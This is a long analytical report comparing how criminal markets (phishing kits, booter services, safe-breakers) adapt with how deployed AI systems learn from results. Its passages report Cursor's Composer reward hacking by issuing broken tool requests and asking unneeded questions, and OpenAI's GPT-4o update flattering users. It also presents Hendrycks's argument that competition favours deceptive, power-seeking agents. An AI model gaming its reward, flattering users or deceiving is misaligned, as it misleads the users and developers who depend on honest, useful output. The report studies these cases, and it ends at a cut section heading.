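# Criminal feedback loops as an early form of deployed learning

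## Feedback, selection and learning: what is being compared

In a criminal feedback loop, the result of one crime changes how someone commits the next. People who run online fraud and malicious software for profit can see, at least roughly, which messages and programs make money. They keep those, drop the rest, and often sell the improved versions to other criminals. Deployed learning, the corresponding process in artificial intelligence (AI), is any lasting change in a released system's behaviour that comes from the results of its own use. This report compares the two to examine whether the criminal process, which has no single designer in charge, previews how AI agents might learn from results once they are at work outside their developers' control.

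The question matters because a system that improves from results may come to do things that nobody chose. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, turns users' reactions into a reward score, trains its Composer model to score higher, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept more of the model's edits (up 2.28%) and sent fewer dissatisfied replies (down 3.13%). But the training process originally discarded every example in which the model had made an invalid request to use a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began to issue broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a broken request could never earn a bad score. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had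 not written. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured goal in a way the designers did not want. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the scoring.

### The criminal trades and the AI agents

The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines phishing as an attempt to acquire sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, through a fraudulent request in an email or on a website, usually by someone posing as a legitimate business. The lure is the message or page that draws the victim in. The same glossary defines malware as a program that someone covertly places on a computer to compromise its data or systems.

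A phishing kit is a ready-made package of files for a fake website that collects victims' details. For *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna gathered 584 kits over two months in 2008. Some came from sites that gave kits away, and others from live phishing sites whose operators had forgotten to remove the package. The kits imitated 49 organisations, mostly banks and auction sites. By then phishing had turned from a small craft into a largely automated trade with specialised roles, and beginners could use kits that others had made.

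In phishing-as-a-service, criminals pay a subscription for a phishing system that somebody else maintains. LabHost, which police broke up in April 2024, offered kits and hosting for a monthly fee. According to Europol's *Organised crime online* (2025), it also supplied a tool that let unskilled criminals monitor and control their attacks in real time, and investigators uncovered over 10,000 users and 40,000 phishing domains. A more recent service, Tycoon 2FA, gave its customers a dashboard that counted visits and captured logins. One developer ran it with partners for marketing, payments and technical support. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), which describes the company's own action against the service, attributes to Tycoon 2FA about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft was blocking by mid-2025. These services are part of a wider market where criminals buy the parts of a crime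 they cannot or would rather not do themselves. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) ranks fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime.

The other side of the comparison is AI agents. Most of them are built on a large language model, a program trained on text, whose weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic AI as a system with persistent objectives that perceives its environment, plans over several steps, acts through tools, reflects on the outcome and adapts. Unlike a plain chat model, which stops after answering, an agent sends the email, runs the code or places the order, and then receives the consequences as new input. It can learn from those consequences, though it may well carry nothing over to the next task. The research field of continual learning studies how to make a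 model keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows.

### Four places to keep a lesson

Results can change later behaviour in at least four ways, and an ordinary shop that sells through an email newsletter could use all of them.

The owner may simply think about it. Orders rose after a newsletter with a recipe in it, so the owner puts a recipe in the next one too. The owner also has an explanation for the rise, which may be wrong, and can apply it to new cases, such as printing a recipe on the shop's paper bags. Because the lesson is in the owner's memory, it may be lost when the owner retires.

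The owner may instead run an A/B test, which shows two versions to comparable groups at the same time and compares the results. The test leaves a record of which version did better, though not why, so a successor can read the result and a sceptic can check it.

Other shops may notice that one newsletter seems to do well and imitate it, without needing to measure anything. The lesson then exists only in the population of newsletters, more of which resemble the successful one than did last year. This is selection, in which a population changes because some variants get copied more than others, whether or not anyone understands why.

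Finally, the shop may let an AI system write the newsletter and feed the orders back into it. The lesson can enter the model's weights, as at Cursor, or it can enter agent memory, the notes or records that an agent stores and reads in later tasks while its weights stay the same. These routes differ in cost, in who controls them and in how deeply they change the system. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, orders the possible changes from stored assets such as memory, through the structure of the agent, down to the weights. The deeper a lesson goes, the more decisions it can influence, and the harder it becomes to trace or reverse. For example, a shopkeeper can delete a note about recipes from the agent's memory, but nobody can find a corresponding line to delete in the weights.

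Real loops combine these processes. Cursor updates a model's weights and then A/B tests the result. A phishing crew may copy a kit, check how much money it makes and think about the results.

### The selection rule

Copying has simple arithmetic. If people copy each version in proportion to its success, then

new share = old share × success rate ÷ average success rate

where the average runs over the whole population, each version counting according to its share. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, a paper on how norms spread among software agents, uses this rule with the biologist's word "fitness" for the success rate. In biology the rule describes reproduction. In economic settings it describes imitation, as agents take up the strategies of those who do well.

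Suppose half the shops in a trade send a newsletter that draws orders from 2% of readers, and the other half send one that draws orders from 3%. The average is 2.5%. If each newsletter's share of shops is multiplied every round by its order rate divided by the average, the better newsletter's share rises to 50% × 3 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. That raises the average to 2.6%, and the next round brings the share to 60% × 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 69%.

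| Round | Share of the 2% newsletter | Share of the 3% newsletter | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 2.50% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 2.60% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% | 2.69% |
| 3 | 23% | 77% | 2.77% |

Each round multiplies the ratio between the two shares by 3 ÷ 2, so ten rounds take the better newsletter above 98%. Even if it started with 1%, it would hold a majority after twelve rounds. Nobody has to know why it works. The cause might be the subject line, the day of the week or an accidental misspelling that makes the sender look human.

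The same ignorance lets users copy other features along with the useful ones. Cova and colleagues found that, among free phishing kits in 2008, more than a third of those on distribution sites and 40% of those on live phishing sites secretly sent the stolen details to somebody other than the criminal using the kit, probably its author. Users who copied a kit because it worked also copied the hidden recipient.

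The rule also leaves a good deal out. It doesn't create new versions, so a version with a share of zero stays at zero until somebody writes it. It takes each round's success rates as given. The example holds them at 2% and 3%, but they can change between rounds, as when readers tire of a newsletter or learn to recognise a scam. The rule also uses true success rates, which nobody observes directly. If each newsletter goes to only 100 readers, the worse one will draw more orders about one time in four by chance, and shops that copy the apparent winner will then copy the wrong one.

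The rule about populations bears on AI because it also describes a single learner. For example, one editor might pick a version of a newsletter at random each morning and, after each order, make that day's version slightly more likely to be picked in future. Let *p* be the probability of choosing a given version, *u* its success rate, *ū* the editor's average success rate, and *s* the size of the adjustment. On mornings when the editor picks this version, *p* rises on average by *s* × *u* × (1 − *p*). On other mornings, it falls on average by *s* × *p* times the success rate of the version picked instead. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives an expected change in *p* of *s* × *p* × (*u* − *ū*). On average, *p* therefore rises when *u* is above *ū* and falls when it is below, just as the version's share would in a population of imitators.

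The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved a result of this kind in 1997. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits them, along with Sato and Crutchfield, with applying the equation, which biologists had used to follow genes across generations, to trial-and-error learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists a version's share of the population in one column and a learner's probability of choosing that version in the other, and summarizes both readings of the equation as "Grow what is above average".

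Shared arithmetic does not prove that natural selection and learning share a mechanism, and behaviour researchers have long disagreed about how similar the two are. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* lays out the positions. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that natural selection and learning by reward are two instances of one causal principle, selection by consequences. McDowell treats them as a single process that repeats at different scales. Burgos and others find the analogy misleading, because natural selection shapes the mechanisms of learning.

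A more practical difference for AI is that many lessons in an agent share the same space, whereas one shop can change its newsletter without affecting any other shop's. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on successive blocks of tasks while keeping the weights frozen. One method rewrote a shared section of the agent's instructions. Accuracy rose by 15.5 percentage points when the agent practised on requests with missing details, where it should ask the user. It lost 13 of those points after the agent practised on complete requests, where unnecessary questions counted against it. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". The selection rule is therefore a fair first description of which behaviours grow, but it doesn't reliably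 predict what else changes when they do.

### Four tests

A comparison this loose needs fixed points, and four questions will serve for criminals and AI systems alike.

*Does anyone measure the result?* A dashboard like Tycoon 2FA's makes measurement possible, but it doesn't show that customers compared one lure with another. What the measure captures also matters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The training reward was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the A/B tests had looked good because the people who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

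A feedback loop exists only if the result of one attempt changes the next, so criminals who count their takings and carry on as before do not have one. Zhou and colleagues apply the same standard to software agents. An agent must later use the experience it stores, not just store it, and a claim of improvement requires comparing the agent with its version before the change.

*Does the change pass to others?* A trick known to one fraudster may never spread, but a kit that includes it can pass it to thousands of strangers. An update to a hosted AI model reaches every user within hours or days. A note in one agent's memory stays with that agent unless someone copies it or many agents share the memory.

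*Can anyone stop it?* OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update three days after completing the release, and the full reversal took around 24 hours. It could do this because it ran every copy. Microsoft, acting under a US court order, seized 330 domains that Tycoon 2FA depended on. A subscription service like this has central infrastructure to seize, unlike a kit that has already spread from person to person. An open-weight model has no such centre either, and its developer cannot withdraw it because anyone can download and run the weights. Stopping one copy or service may also only redirect the activity. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders who are blocked move to another target, place or method. Microsoft reports that attackers who lost other phishing tools often shifted to Tycoon 2FA. Criminologists use the term adaptation for the slower process in which offenders as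 a population find new weaknesses after a preventive measure.

### Three views

People who have considered these questions tend toward one of three views. The first is that criminal markets learn much as an evolving population does, with useful methods spreading and improving whether or not anyone understands them, and that AI agents that learn from results after deployment should be expected to do the same. The second, more sceptical view is that criminals mostly copy, measure little, reuse old material for years, and succeed by repeating the same attempts at little expense, which would make them a weak model for a system that does update on its results. The third is that the danger comes from the reward itself, because an AI system trained to get results from people can learn to deceive them even if no criminal is ever involved.

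## The case that criminal markets learn as an evolving population does

Criminologists developed the first of these views in the 1990s, with cars, locks and banknotes in mind. Its main author is Paul Ekblom, then a researcher at the Home Office, the British government department responsible for policing. *Gearing Up Against Crime* (Ekblom, 1997) was written for people who design things that criminals might steal, forge or misuse. Designers usually picture an honest user, but offenders search the same product for weaknesses and keep searching after the designers have moved on to other work. Ekblom concluded that every preventive measure becomes obsolete sooner or later, and advised designers to leave room for upgrades.

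Knowledge about prevention ages in the same way. In *From the Source to the Mainstream Is Uphill*, Ekblom calls it a wasting asset and warns that a collection of measures that used to work is worse than useless. Preventers therefore have to find and spread new measures faster than offenders and social change can undo the old ones. In *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001–02), Ekblom says that crime will rise if preventers do not innovate faster than criminals. The Police Foundation's *Crime prevention must become a central, systematised feature of public policy* (2026) describes police organisations as falling further behind and argues for preventing the race altogether.

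### Safes and safe-breakers

Ekblom (1999), in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, illustrates the race with the history of safes, a case he took from the criminologist Neal Shover.

The contest began in the middle of the nineteenth century. By about 1900, safe-breakers had driven makers to use manganese steel, which resists both drilling and fire. After the First World War the oxyacetylene torch came into wide use, and thieves could cut through the steel. Makers responded with walls that alternated steel with copper, which conducts heat away and made the torch almost useless. From the 1920s to the 1950s, thieves therefore turned to the locks. Some bought lock mechanisms legally and took them apart to look for weaknesses, while others developed tools for pulling the locks out. After the Second World War, drill bits tipped with carbide or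 diamond briefly made the walls vulnerable again, until makers found new laminates that broke most bits. Alarms were also improving, which left thieves less time to work undisturbed. Defeating the alarms took expensive electronic equipment and specialist knowledge. Thieves who could get neither had to give up, and the trade nearly died out.

Nobody planned this sequence, and some of its largest shifts came from outside the contest. Industry developed torches and hard drill bits for legitimate work, and thieves adopted them. Ekblom calls such events disturbances, and his 1997 paper gives another example from retail. Small shops with staff behind a counter were almost perfectly protected against theft, but supermarkets replaced them for commercial reasons and made theft much easier.

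The end of safecracking also shows that an arms race can stop. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 11*, part of a manual for crime analysts, cites it as a case where technology brought lasting relief. Ekblom adds that a criminal trade, unlike an extinct bird, can come back, but that its new members would need a long time to become proficient and might have to rebuild their network. Safe-breakers' skills were mostly in their heads and hands, whereas a phishing kit or an AI model is a file, so its users would lose much less after a few idle years.

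### Why most offenders need not be gifted

Most offenders, unlike safe-breakers, are not specialists. Ekblom's 1997 paper reports interviews with active burglars in St Louis, many of whom acted on impulse because they needed money at once for debts, drugs or a party. These burglars hardly chose their targets, let alone studied them.

A population of such people can still improve if a few able offenders do the research and the others copy it. George Bliss, a Victorian-era American bank burglar, bought combination locks as they came on the market, studied their mechanisms and invented a small device that defeated them. According to police lore, modern car thieves rent new models to look for weak points. Ekblom argues that the results of such "professional" research may pass to a much wider circle of amateurs, so a handful of determined pioneers can have a disproportionate effect. Most offenders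 in the population can then use methods they could not have invented, though they still depend on the pioneers for new ones.

Ekblom's claim that this is literally evolution requires the opposing sides to vary, adapt, survive at different rates and reproduce the characteristics they have built up. He holds that both reasoning people and natural selection can meet these conditions. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that evolution is an algorithm, a series of steps that gives the same sort of result in any medium, just as 2 + 2 makes 4 on fingers or on an abacus. But he does not say that crime and biology follow the same algorithm. Criminals can pass on what they learned during their lives, and they can teach contemporaries as well as the next generation. Both differences should make criminal methods change faster than species do.

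His later paper links this to a rule from the social scientist Donald Campbell, who held that biological evolution, creative thought and cultural change all work by blind variation and selective retention. Variation is blind if it happens without knowledge of which variants will succeed. Ekblom applies the rule cautiously, because researchers disagree about whether ideas replicate as genes do, and people who copy a method often have to rebuild it from incomplete information, as they do when they retell a joke. Digital crime fits the theory better than burglary in this respect, because a computer copies a file exactly.

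The evidence is the weak point of this case. In 1997 Ekblom acknowledged that little was known systematically about how offenders develop methods or pass them on, because researchers who interviewed offenders had not concentrated on the subject. His cases are mostly anecdotes about methods that changed, so they show that criminals innovate but not how often, and a collection of such cases would tend to leave out thieves who used the same method for decades.

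### Crime as a cultural trait

The criminologist Bryan Vila had reached a similar position in 1994 from the study of whole populations. Lawrence Cohen and Richard Machalek had already proposed an evolutionary theory of crimes that take property from others, and Vila's *A General Paradigm for Understanding Criminal Behavior* extended it to all crimes that require intent. Vila treats a crime as a strategy, meaning a rule about what to do in a given situation. In his account, people pick up strategies through ordinary social learning, often without consciously estimating costs and benefits. More successful strategies are more likely to pass from person to person, so they become more common over time.

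Vila's account also covers strategies whose success depends on how many people use them, a case the simple selection rule leaves open. People protect themselves better when crime rises, which makes crime less rewarding. Once crime falls, they turn their money and attention to other problems, and crime becomes easier and more rewarding again.

A small invented example shows where this leads. Suppose honest work brings in 8 units a week, and crime brings in 10 − 40*x*, where *x* is the share of people who live by crime. If 2% do so, crime pays 9.2 and attracts recruits. If 10% do so, it pays only 6 and people leave it. The two incomes are equal when

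10 − 40*x* = 8, so *x* = 5%.

The population tends to move back towards that share from either side. Vila concludes that some crime will probably always exist, although policy can change how much. In the example, better protection would lower the 10 or raise the 40, and better jobs would raise the 8. The example uses a straight-line relation for simplicity. Vila's earlier work assumed such a relation between protection and the rewards of crime, but the 1994 paper warns that the true shape may differ.

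Like Ekblom, Vila expects protective measures to set off arms races. Some thieves responded to anti-theft alarms by hijacking cars in traffic instead of stealing parked ones. Vila therefore puts more hope in improving children's early lives, so that fewer people come to favour force, fraud or stealth. He estimates that results would begin to appear after about 15 years.

Vila calls this a paradigm, or "pre-theory", and it should be treated as one. The paper ends with seven testable assertions, most of them about how people become inclined to crime. Testing them would not directly show whether profitable methods spread faster than unprofitable ones, the claim that matters most for a comparison with AI.

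### Displacement and adaptation

Prevention can reduce crime even though offenders adapt, because blocking one crime does not always lead to another, an effect known as displacement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reviews have found that many preventive programmes cause little or no displacement, and that the displacement they do cause seldom cancels the benefit in full. Sometimes crime also falls outside the area or targets that a programme covers. Ekblom accepted in 1997 that displacement was at worst partial.

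The finding is evidence against the idea that criminals always find another way at once. It is much weaker evidence about adaptation, which happens across the whole population and over a longer time. An evaluation that ends after a year can correctly report no displacement and still miss a method that somebody discovers in the fifth year.

Credit card fraud in Britain shows the difference, but it is hard to interpret. In the mid-1990s, under an agreement between the police, the Home Office and the card issuers, shops had to seek authorisation for smaller purchases than before, and banks sent new cards by more secure methods. Losses fell markedly, but some years later they began to climb again, mainly because of counterfeit cards and purchases made without the card present. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing presents this as adaptation. But internet shopping was also expanding rapidly,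 and it would have created new openings for fraud even if no earlier fraudster had learned anything. The Center's definition of adaptation allows for this, since it includes new offenders who take advantage of changed opportunities. A rise in crime after a period of successful prevention therefore fits the evolutionary view but doesn't prove that learning caused the rise.

Displacement may also help offenders adapt. Ekblom reports a speculation by the criminologist Ronald Clarke about steering-column locks. Germany required them on all cars, and car crime there stayed low. Britain phased them in on new cars, so thieves could move to older ones. Clarke suggests that the older cars kept British thieves in business while they recruited and taught newcomers and gradually worked out how to beat the locks, whereas Germany's sudden change interrupted this process. The two countries differ in many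 other ways, so this remains a hypothesis, but it identifies a mechanism by which a partial defence gives offenders both an income and something to practise on.

Ekblom and Pease (2014), in *Innovation and Crime Prevention*, apply the same reasoning to the fall in crime across the Western world in the 1990s, which they interpret as a temporary advantage for preventers, notably through better vehicle security. They also point out that such claims are hard to test with crime statistics. The recorded category "car theft" stays the same while the methods behind it change, so the figures can stay flat despite a great deal of innovation by both offenders and preventers.

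### Evidence that offenders learn from results

The clearest measurements of individual learning concern the risk of arrest. The Pathways to Desistance study followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court had found them guilty, mostly of felonies. They were 16 on average when they joined. Researchers interviewed them every six months for three years and then annually, reached about 90% of them each time, and compared their answers with official records. In 2011 Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran used these data to study whether offenders revise their estimate of the chance of being caught.

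They treated each offender as a Bayesian learner, someone who combines an earlier belief with new evidence. The evidence was the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes that the person admitted to. In a simple version of such a model,

new estimate = (*w* × old estimate + arrests) ÷ (*w* + crimes)

where *w* is the number of past crimes that the old estimate is worth. Take a beginner who puts the risk at 30%, with *w* = 10. After one more crime, an arrest raises the estimate to 4 ÷ 11, or 36%, and an escape lowers it to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. For a veteran with the same estimate and *w* = 100, an arrest raises it only to 31 ÷ 101, or just under 31%.

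The real offenders behaved broadly like this. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a US Justice Department bulletin, report that an arrest raised perceived risk by about 5% on average, divided by the number of crimes committed, so one arrest among ten crimes would have about a tenth of the effect. Perceived risk was lower when crimes went undetected, and experienced offenders reacted less to an arrest than beginners did. An arrest for a crime that brings in money, such as theft, changed the perceived risk of that kind of crime but not of assault.

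To complete a feedback loop, an offender who revises a belief must also change the next attempt. Among offenders who put their risk of arrest below about 30%, Loughran and colleagues found no link between a rise in that estimate and less offending. Between 30% and 90%, offending declined steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it declined more sharply. Many young offenders could therefore learn that crime was riskier than they had thought and carry on as before. The study also measured only what offenders learned about getting caught, not whether they became better at stealing or whether anyone copied them.

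Research on drug trafficking comes closer to describing learning by organisations. The political scientist Michael Kenney interviewed former traffickers and officials for *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), which compares Colombian trafficking networks and terrorist groups with the government agencies that pursue them. In what he calls competitive adaptation, traffickers gather information about enforcement, interpret it and change their routes or practices. The agencies do the same in return, and each side then has to respond to what the other has learned. Much of the traffickers' knowledge is practical skill learned on the job. Small, loosely connected groups can often act on their knowledge faster than a large bureaucracy can.

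Kenney's traffickers think about their failures, which goes beyond selection. In practice, this kind of learning is hard to tell apart from selection, because both make the trade look more cautious to an outsider. If police arrest the careless traffickers first, those who remain will be more careful on average even if none of them has changed. The difference may not matter much for predicting crime, but it matters a good deal for judging whether criminals resemble a learning AI system, because such a system changes its own behaviour in response to results.

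### From criminals to AI agents

Ekblom anticipated part of the connection in 1999. He imagined software agents that would search computer networks for signs of criminal transactions, and noted that criminals could build their own agents "to seek loopholes in financial systems". In his account, the agents were tools that people used against each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, goes further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that AI agents may themselves become the evolving population.

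Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must retain their traits, and some variants must leave more copies than others, which is called differential fitness. These conditions don't require genes or living things. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet them, and that competition among companies and armed forces will then favour agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

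Released agents would meet the first condition, though to different degrees. All copies of a hosted model share the same weights at any given time, so they vary mainly in their instructions, tools and memories. Copies of an open-weight model also vary in their weights, because anyone with the equipment can retrain them.

Retention can be stronger than it is among criminals because someone can copy a model's weights or a memory file perfectly, while no apprentice safe-breaker could copy a master's skill that way. But it can also be weaker, because a single agent that keeps learning may overwrite what it knew. Chen and colleagues found that practice on one kind of request erased most of the gains from another. A useful trait is therefore most likely to last when someone saves a copy and stops training it.

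Differential fitness is the least certain of the conditions. An agent that makes money for its owner leads to more agents like it only if somebody clones it, sells it, imitates it or trains the next version on its results, as Cursor does systematically with its coding model. If nobody does, there is no selection. The advantage must also last for several rounds. If a developer replaces the underlying model every few months, traits that helped the old agents may be useless or absent in the new ones.

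Even if released agents met all three conditions, it would follow only that whatever gets copied becomes more common. Whether that is harmful depends on why people copy it. In fraud, a more profitable lure is normally more damaging, because the criminal's gain is the victim's loss. But a company that picks a coding agent wants working code, so its choice can make agents more useful. Hendrycks therefore also needs the premise that competition will often reward deception or the pursuit of power. Criminal markets support that premise for agents that criminals select. They support it much less for agents that honest customers select, although those customers can also prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one.

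### The objection from design

People plan both burglaries and AI systems, whereas natural selection has no plan. According to this objection, it is therefore wrong to describe a series of deliberate decisions as evolution, and developers who do not want deceptive agents can simply choose not to build them.

Ekblom replies that a contest can still be evolutionary when its participants act intentionally. His conditions apply whether the moves come from reasoning or from natural selection, and he notes that Darwin modeled natural selection on livestock breeding, in which people deliberately choose the parents. Designers produce variants without knowing which will succeed, and other people copy the ones that do. Designers also do not choose every trait. Cursor's engineers set out to build a better coding assistant, but the training rewarded broken tool requests that none of them had asked for.

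Still, design changes what selection can do. Bacteria develop drug resistance one mutation at a time, and each step must bring an immediate advantage. People, as Ekblom observes, can take two steps back to move three forward. A designer can therefore reach a solution that blind selection would never find, and can also give up a profitable feature because of where it might lead. Vila similarly notes that humans, unlike any other organism, can intentionally guide the evolution of their culture.

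The objection is therefore strongest where one party decides what gets copied. A company that runs a hosted model can reject a variant that users like, as OpenAI eventually did with its flattering update. The criminal comparison fits open-weight agents much better, because thousands of people adapt and exchange them. If one person refuses to use a deceptive version, others can go on copying it, as they can in a market for phishing kits.

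Competition can make the two more alike. A company that turns down a profitable variant may lose customers to a rival that accepts it, which is why Hendrycks calls for careful design and also for institutions that encourage cooperation. Ekblom also thinks it is better to avoid arms races than to run them, though he concedes that nobody can negotiate a treaty with criminals. But AI companies and governments can negotiate with one another, and Ekblom cites a precedent from the 1920s, when a treaty among naval powers including the United States, Britain, France and Japan held off a race to build battleships.

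## The case that criminal markets copy more than they learn

Sceptics accept that profitable methods spread among criminals, but they doubt that the methods improve much as they spread, or that improvement explains why online crime has grown. Four of the main papers on this side share an author, the Edinburgh social scientist Ben Collier, so their agreement counts for less than that of four independent teams. The papers describe most cybercriminals as people who run small businesses with tools made by others.

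### Crime as a small business

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercrime as entrepreneurship and follows a new kind of crime through six stages. Preconditions make the crime possible. Barriers to entry, such as a rare skill, keep most people out. Pathways to scale turn an experiment into a business, and bottlenecks slow its growth. Weak or absent defenders let it continue. Finally, saturation sets a limit, for example through competition for the same resources.

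Booters, which charge a fee to flood a website or home internet connection with traffic and knock it offline, can be followed through all six. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues held eleven interview sessions with people who ran or maintained these services and searched an archive of criminal forums and chat channels.

Booters, which rent out cyberattacks, emerged partly because the owners of botnets, or networks of infected computers, wanted to make money from them. A former provider said that creating a booter was easy and supplying the attack power was the tricky part, but newcomers could resell capacity from an established service. One provider got 70% of its power from other sites. Booters reached a large scale because their customers needed no technical skill. Upkeep was the bottleneck, since servers failed, hosting and payment companies closed accounts,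 and few providers knew how to automate the work. Defences were weak partly because each customer's offence was too petty to interest the police. Competition saturated the market, as providers needed the same customers and similar machines, and customers moved quickly to a rival when a service went down.

A crime can pass through most of these stages while the criminals learn very little. A new payment system or a distracted police force can make an unchanged method more profitable. Growth in a crime is therefore poor evidence of learning, as the rise in British card fraud during the spread of internet shopping also suggested. But the framework still allows for learning. At the third stage, entrepreneurs compete to find a way to grow, and others can copy what the successful ones discover.

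### Why criminals invent so little

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) use the six stages to explain why they expect the cybercrime underground to invent little. They define the underground as the forums and small services where most low-level offenders meet, excluding organised crime groups and states.

The first obstacle is that a criminal start-up cannot raise outside capital, so it has to pay for experiments from its own takings. A post about *Silicon den* on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, compares this to running a tech start-up with the finances of an ice-cream stall.

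Suppose an established scheme brings in 100 a week, while a new one brings in 60 in its first week and 10 more each week as its operators get better at it. The new scheme catches up in week five, but by then its operators have lost 100 in income (40 + 30 + 20 + 10), which they do not recover until the end of week nine. A company with investors could wait that long. People who live on each week's takings may see the sense in Ekblom's two steps back, but they cannot afford the lost income, so they will probably return to the old scheme after a week or two and never discover that the new one was better.

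Information is also scarce because the underground has only weak ways of passing it on. Selection is harsh because competitors prey on young ventures, no institution protects them, police close some of them, and legitimate technology firms hire away talent. This harshness doesn't necessarily favour the evolutionary view, because new methods often work worst at first and may disappear before they show what they can do. Harsh selection widens differences in success, which makes a better method spread faster, but only if it survives that early period.

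Finally, people copy early successes. Once a technique works in one area, others may adopt it in their own without exploring alternatives, and the population settles on an adequate method. Old methods also keep working, so an offender who dislikes extra work has little reason to replace them. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, cite a British government estimate from 2011 that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided.

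Most new kinds of attack come from universities, security companies and government agencies, and criminals may not use them. Collier and Clayton give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. Researchers discussed it widely, but criminals never used it at scale.

### What the sceptics credit criminals with

Hughes and colleagues do find significant innovation in how criminals organise themselves, make money and use other people's technology. EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that became popular with organised criminals, repurposed existing technology. A specialist firm, rather than an established crime group, developed it for criminal customers.

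Ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a harder case for the sceptics. Collier and Clayton describe how ransomware gangs moved from targeting individuals to targeting companies, and began stealing sensitive data so that they could still threaten victims who had backups. They classify these as changes in the organisation of an existing crime, with little technical novelty, which is reasonable in a paper about technical skill. For a comparison with learning AI, whether the result of one attempt changed the next matters much more than whether the code was new. A gang that starts stealing data because victims with backups have refused to pay has completed a feedback loop, even if it uses only old tools. But an outside observer would see the same change in the trade if the gang had merely copied a rival.

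Hughes and colleagues also use their theory to set bounds on how generative AI might change cybercrime. In the larger case, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex, AI agents supply a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that lets one person run an operation that now takes a group. People would still have to maintain unreliable systems and deal with police and rivals. In the smaller case, vibercrime, chatbots help with coding and administration, but business models stay largely the same. The forum posts they examined, including some from late 2025, were closer to the smaller case.

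Both scenarios concern how much work AI takes over, which is little guide to whether deployed systems learn. An agent that repeated the same fraud unchanged a million times would fit the scenario with more automation, although it would have learned nothing. A modest tool that revised its messages after each reply would be learning even if it replaced nobody.

### The trouble with "sophisticated"

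Official statements often describe attacks as sophisticated even when the methods are old. In 2015 several British teenagers broke into the systems of TalkTalk, an internet provider, and took customer details. The company said that attacks were becoming increasingly sophisticated, but the teenagers had used a method older than they were. A regulator later fined TalkTalk £400,000 for failing to take basic security measures.

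Collier and Clayton attribute the habit of calling cybercrime "sophisticated" to incentives. A company looks less negligent if its attackers seem highly skilled, and its IT department can ask for a bigger budget. Police can excuse a failure or take more credit for an arrest, and security firms can sell more elaborate products. The attackers are flattered by the description. Some people who use the word don't know how easy these crimes have become.

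U.S. courts can lengthen a fraud sentence if the offender used "sophisticated means." They found such means in 2.9% of fraud cases in 2005 and 11.7% in 2013. The legal scholar Miriam Baer attributes the rise to a falling threshold, because ordinary technology had made it easy to use methods that once took skill.

This criticism removes some of the evidence for the evolutionary view, which often relies on reports that offenders are getting cleverer. It doesn't show that offenders aren't improving, because a company has the same reasons to exaggerate when an attack is new. Collier and Clayton accept that some attacks are sophisticated. They cite the SolarWinds intrusion, which gave attackers access to thousands of corporate and government systems, and Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. Most of their examples of real sophistication involve groups or companies with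 far more resources than an ordinary fraudster.

### Dull work and burnout

Much of the labour behind cybercrime resembles a tedious office job. The people Collier and colleagues interviewed spent most of their time restarting servers, answering complaints and replacing closed accounts. Some liked the routine at first because they could earn money while playing games or smoking cannabis, but it later wore them down. One provider lost all motivation after almost a year and left, saying it "wasn't challenging enough at all."

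Burnout matters for learning because these workers' knowledge is mostly practical. They try things, keep what helps and pass rules of thumb to one another, often with little idea why they work. When an experienced administrator quits, some of that knowledge may be lost.

But these habits are also a form of learning. Collier and Clayton write that an administrator will often try approaches at random until one works, "without ever knowing why". They offer this as evidence of low skill, but it is also a feedback loop that closely matches Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. The services also undergo selection. Collier and colleagues found that the few that handled maintenance well tended to grow, while others appeared and vanished.

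These administrators learn how to keep a service running. A more reliable booter does more harm, but its operators don't need to find out which attacks hurt victims most, because customers choose the targets. The study also covers only English-language booters and mainly people in the hacker subculture. A fraud crew whose income depends on persuading victims has more reason to study its own results.

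### How a distrustful trade became an industry

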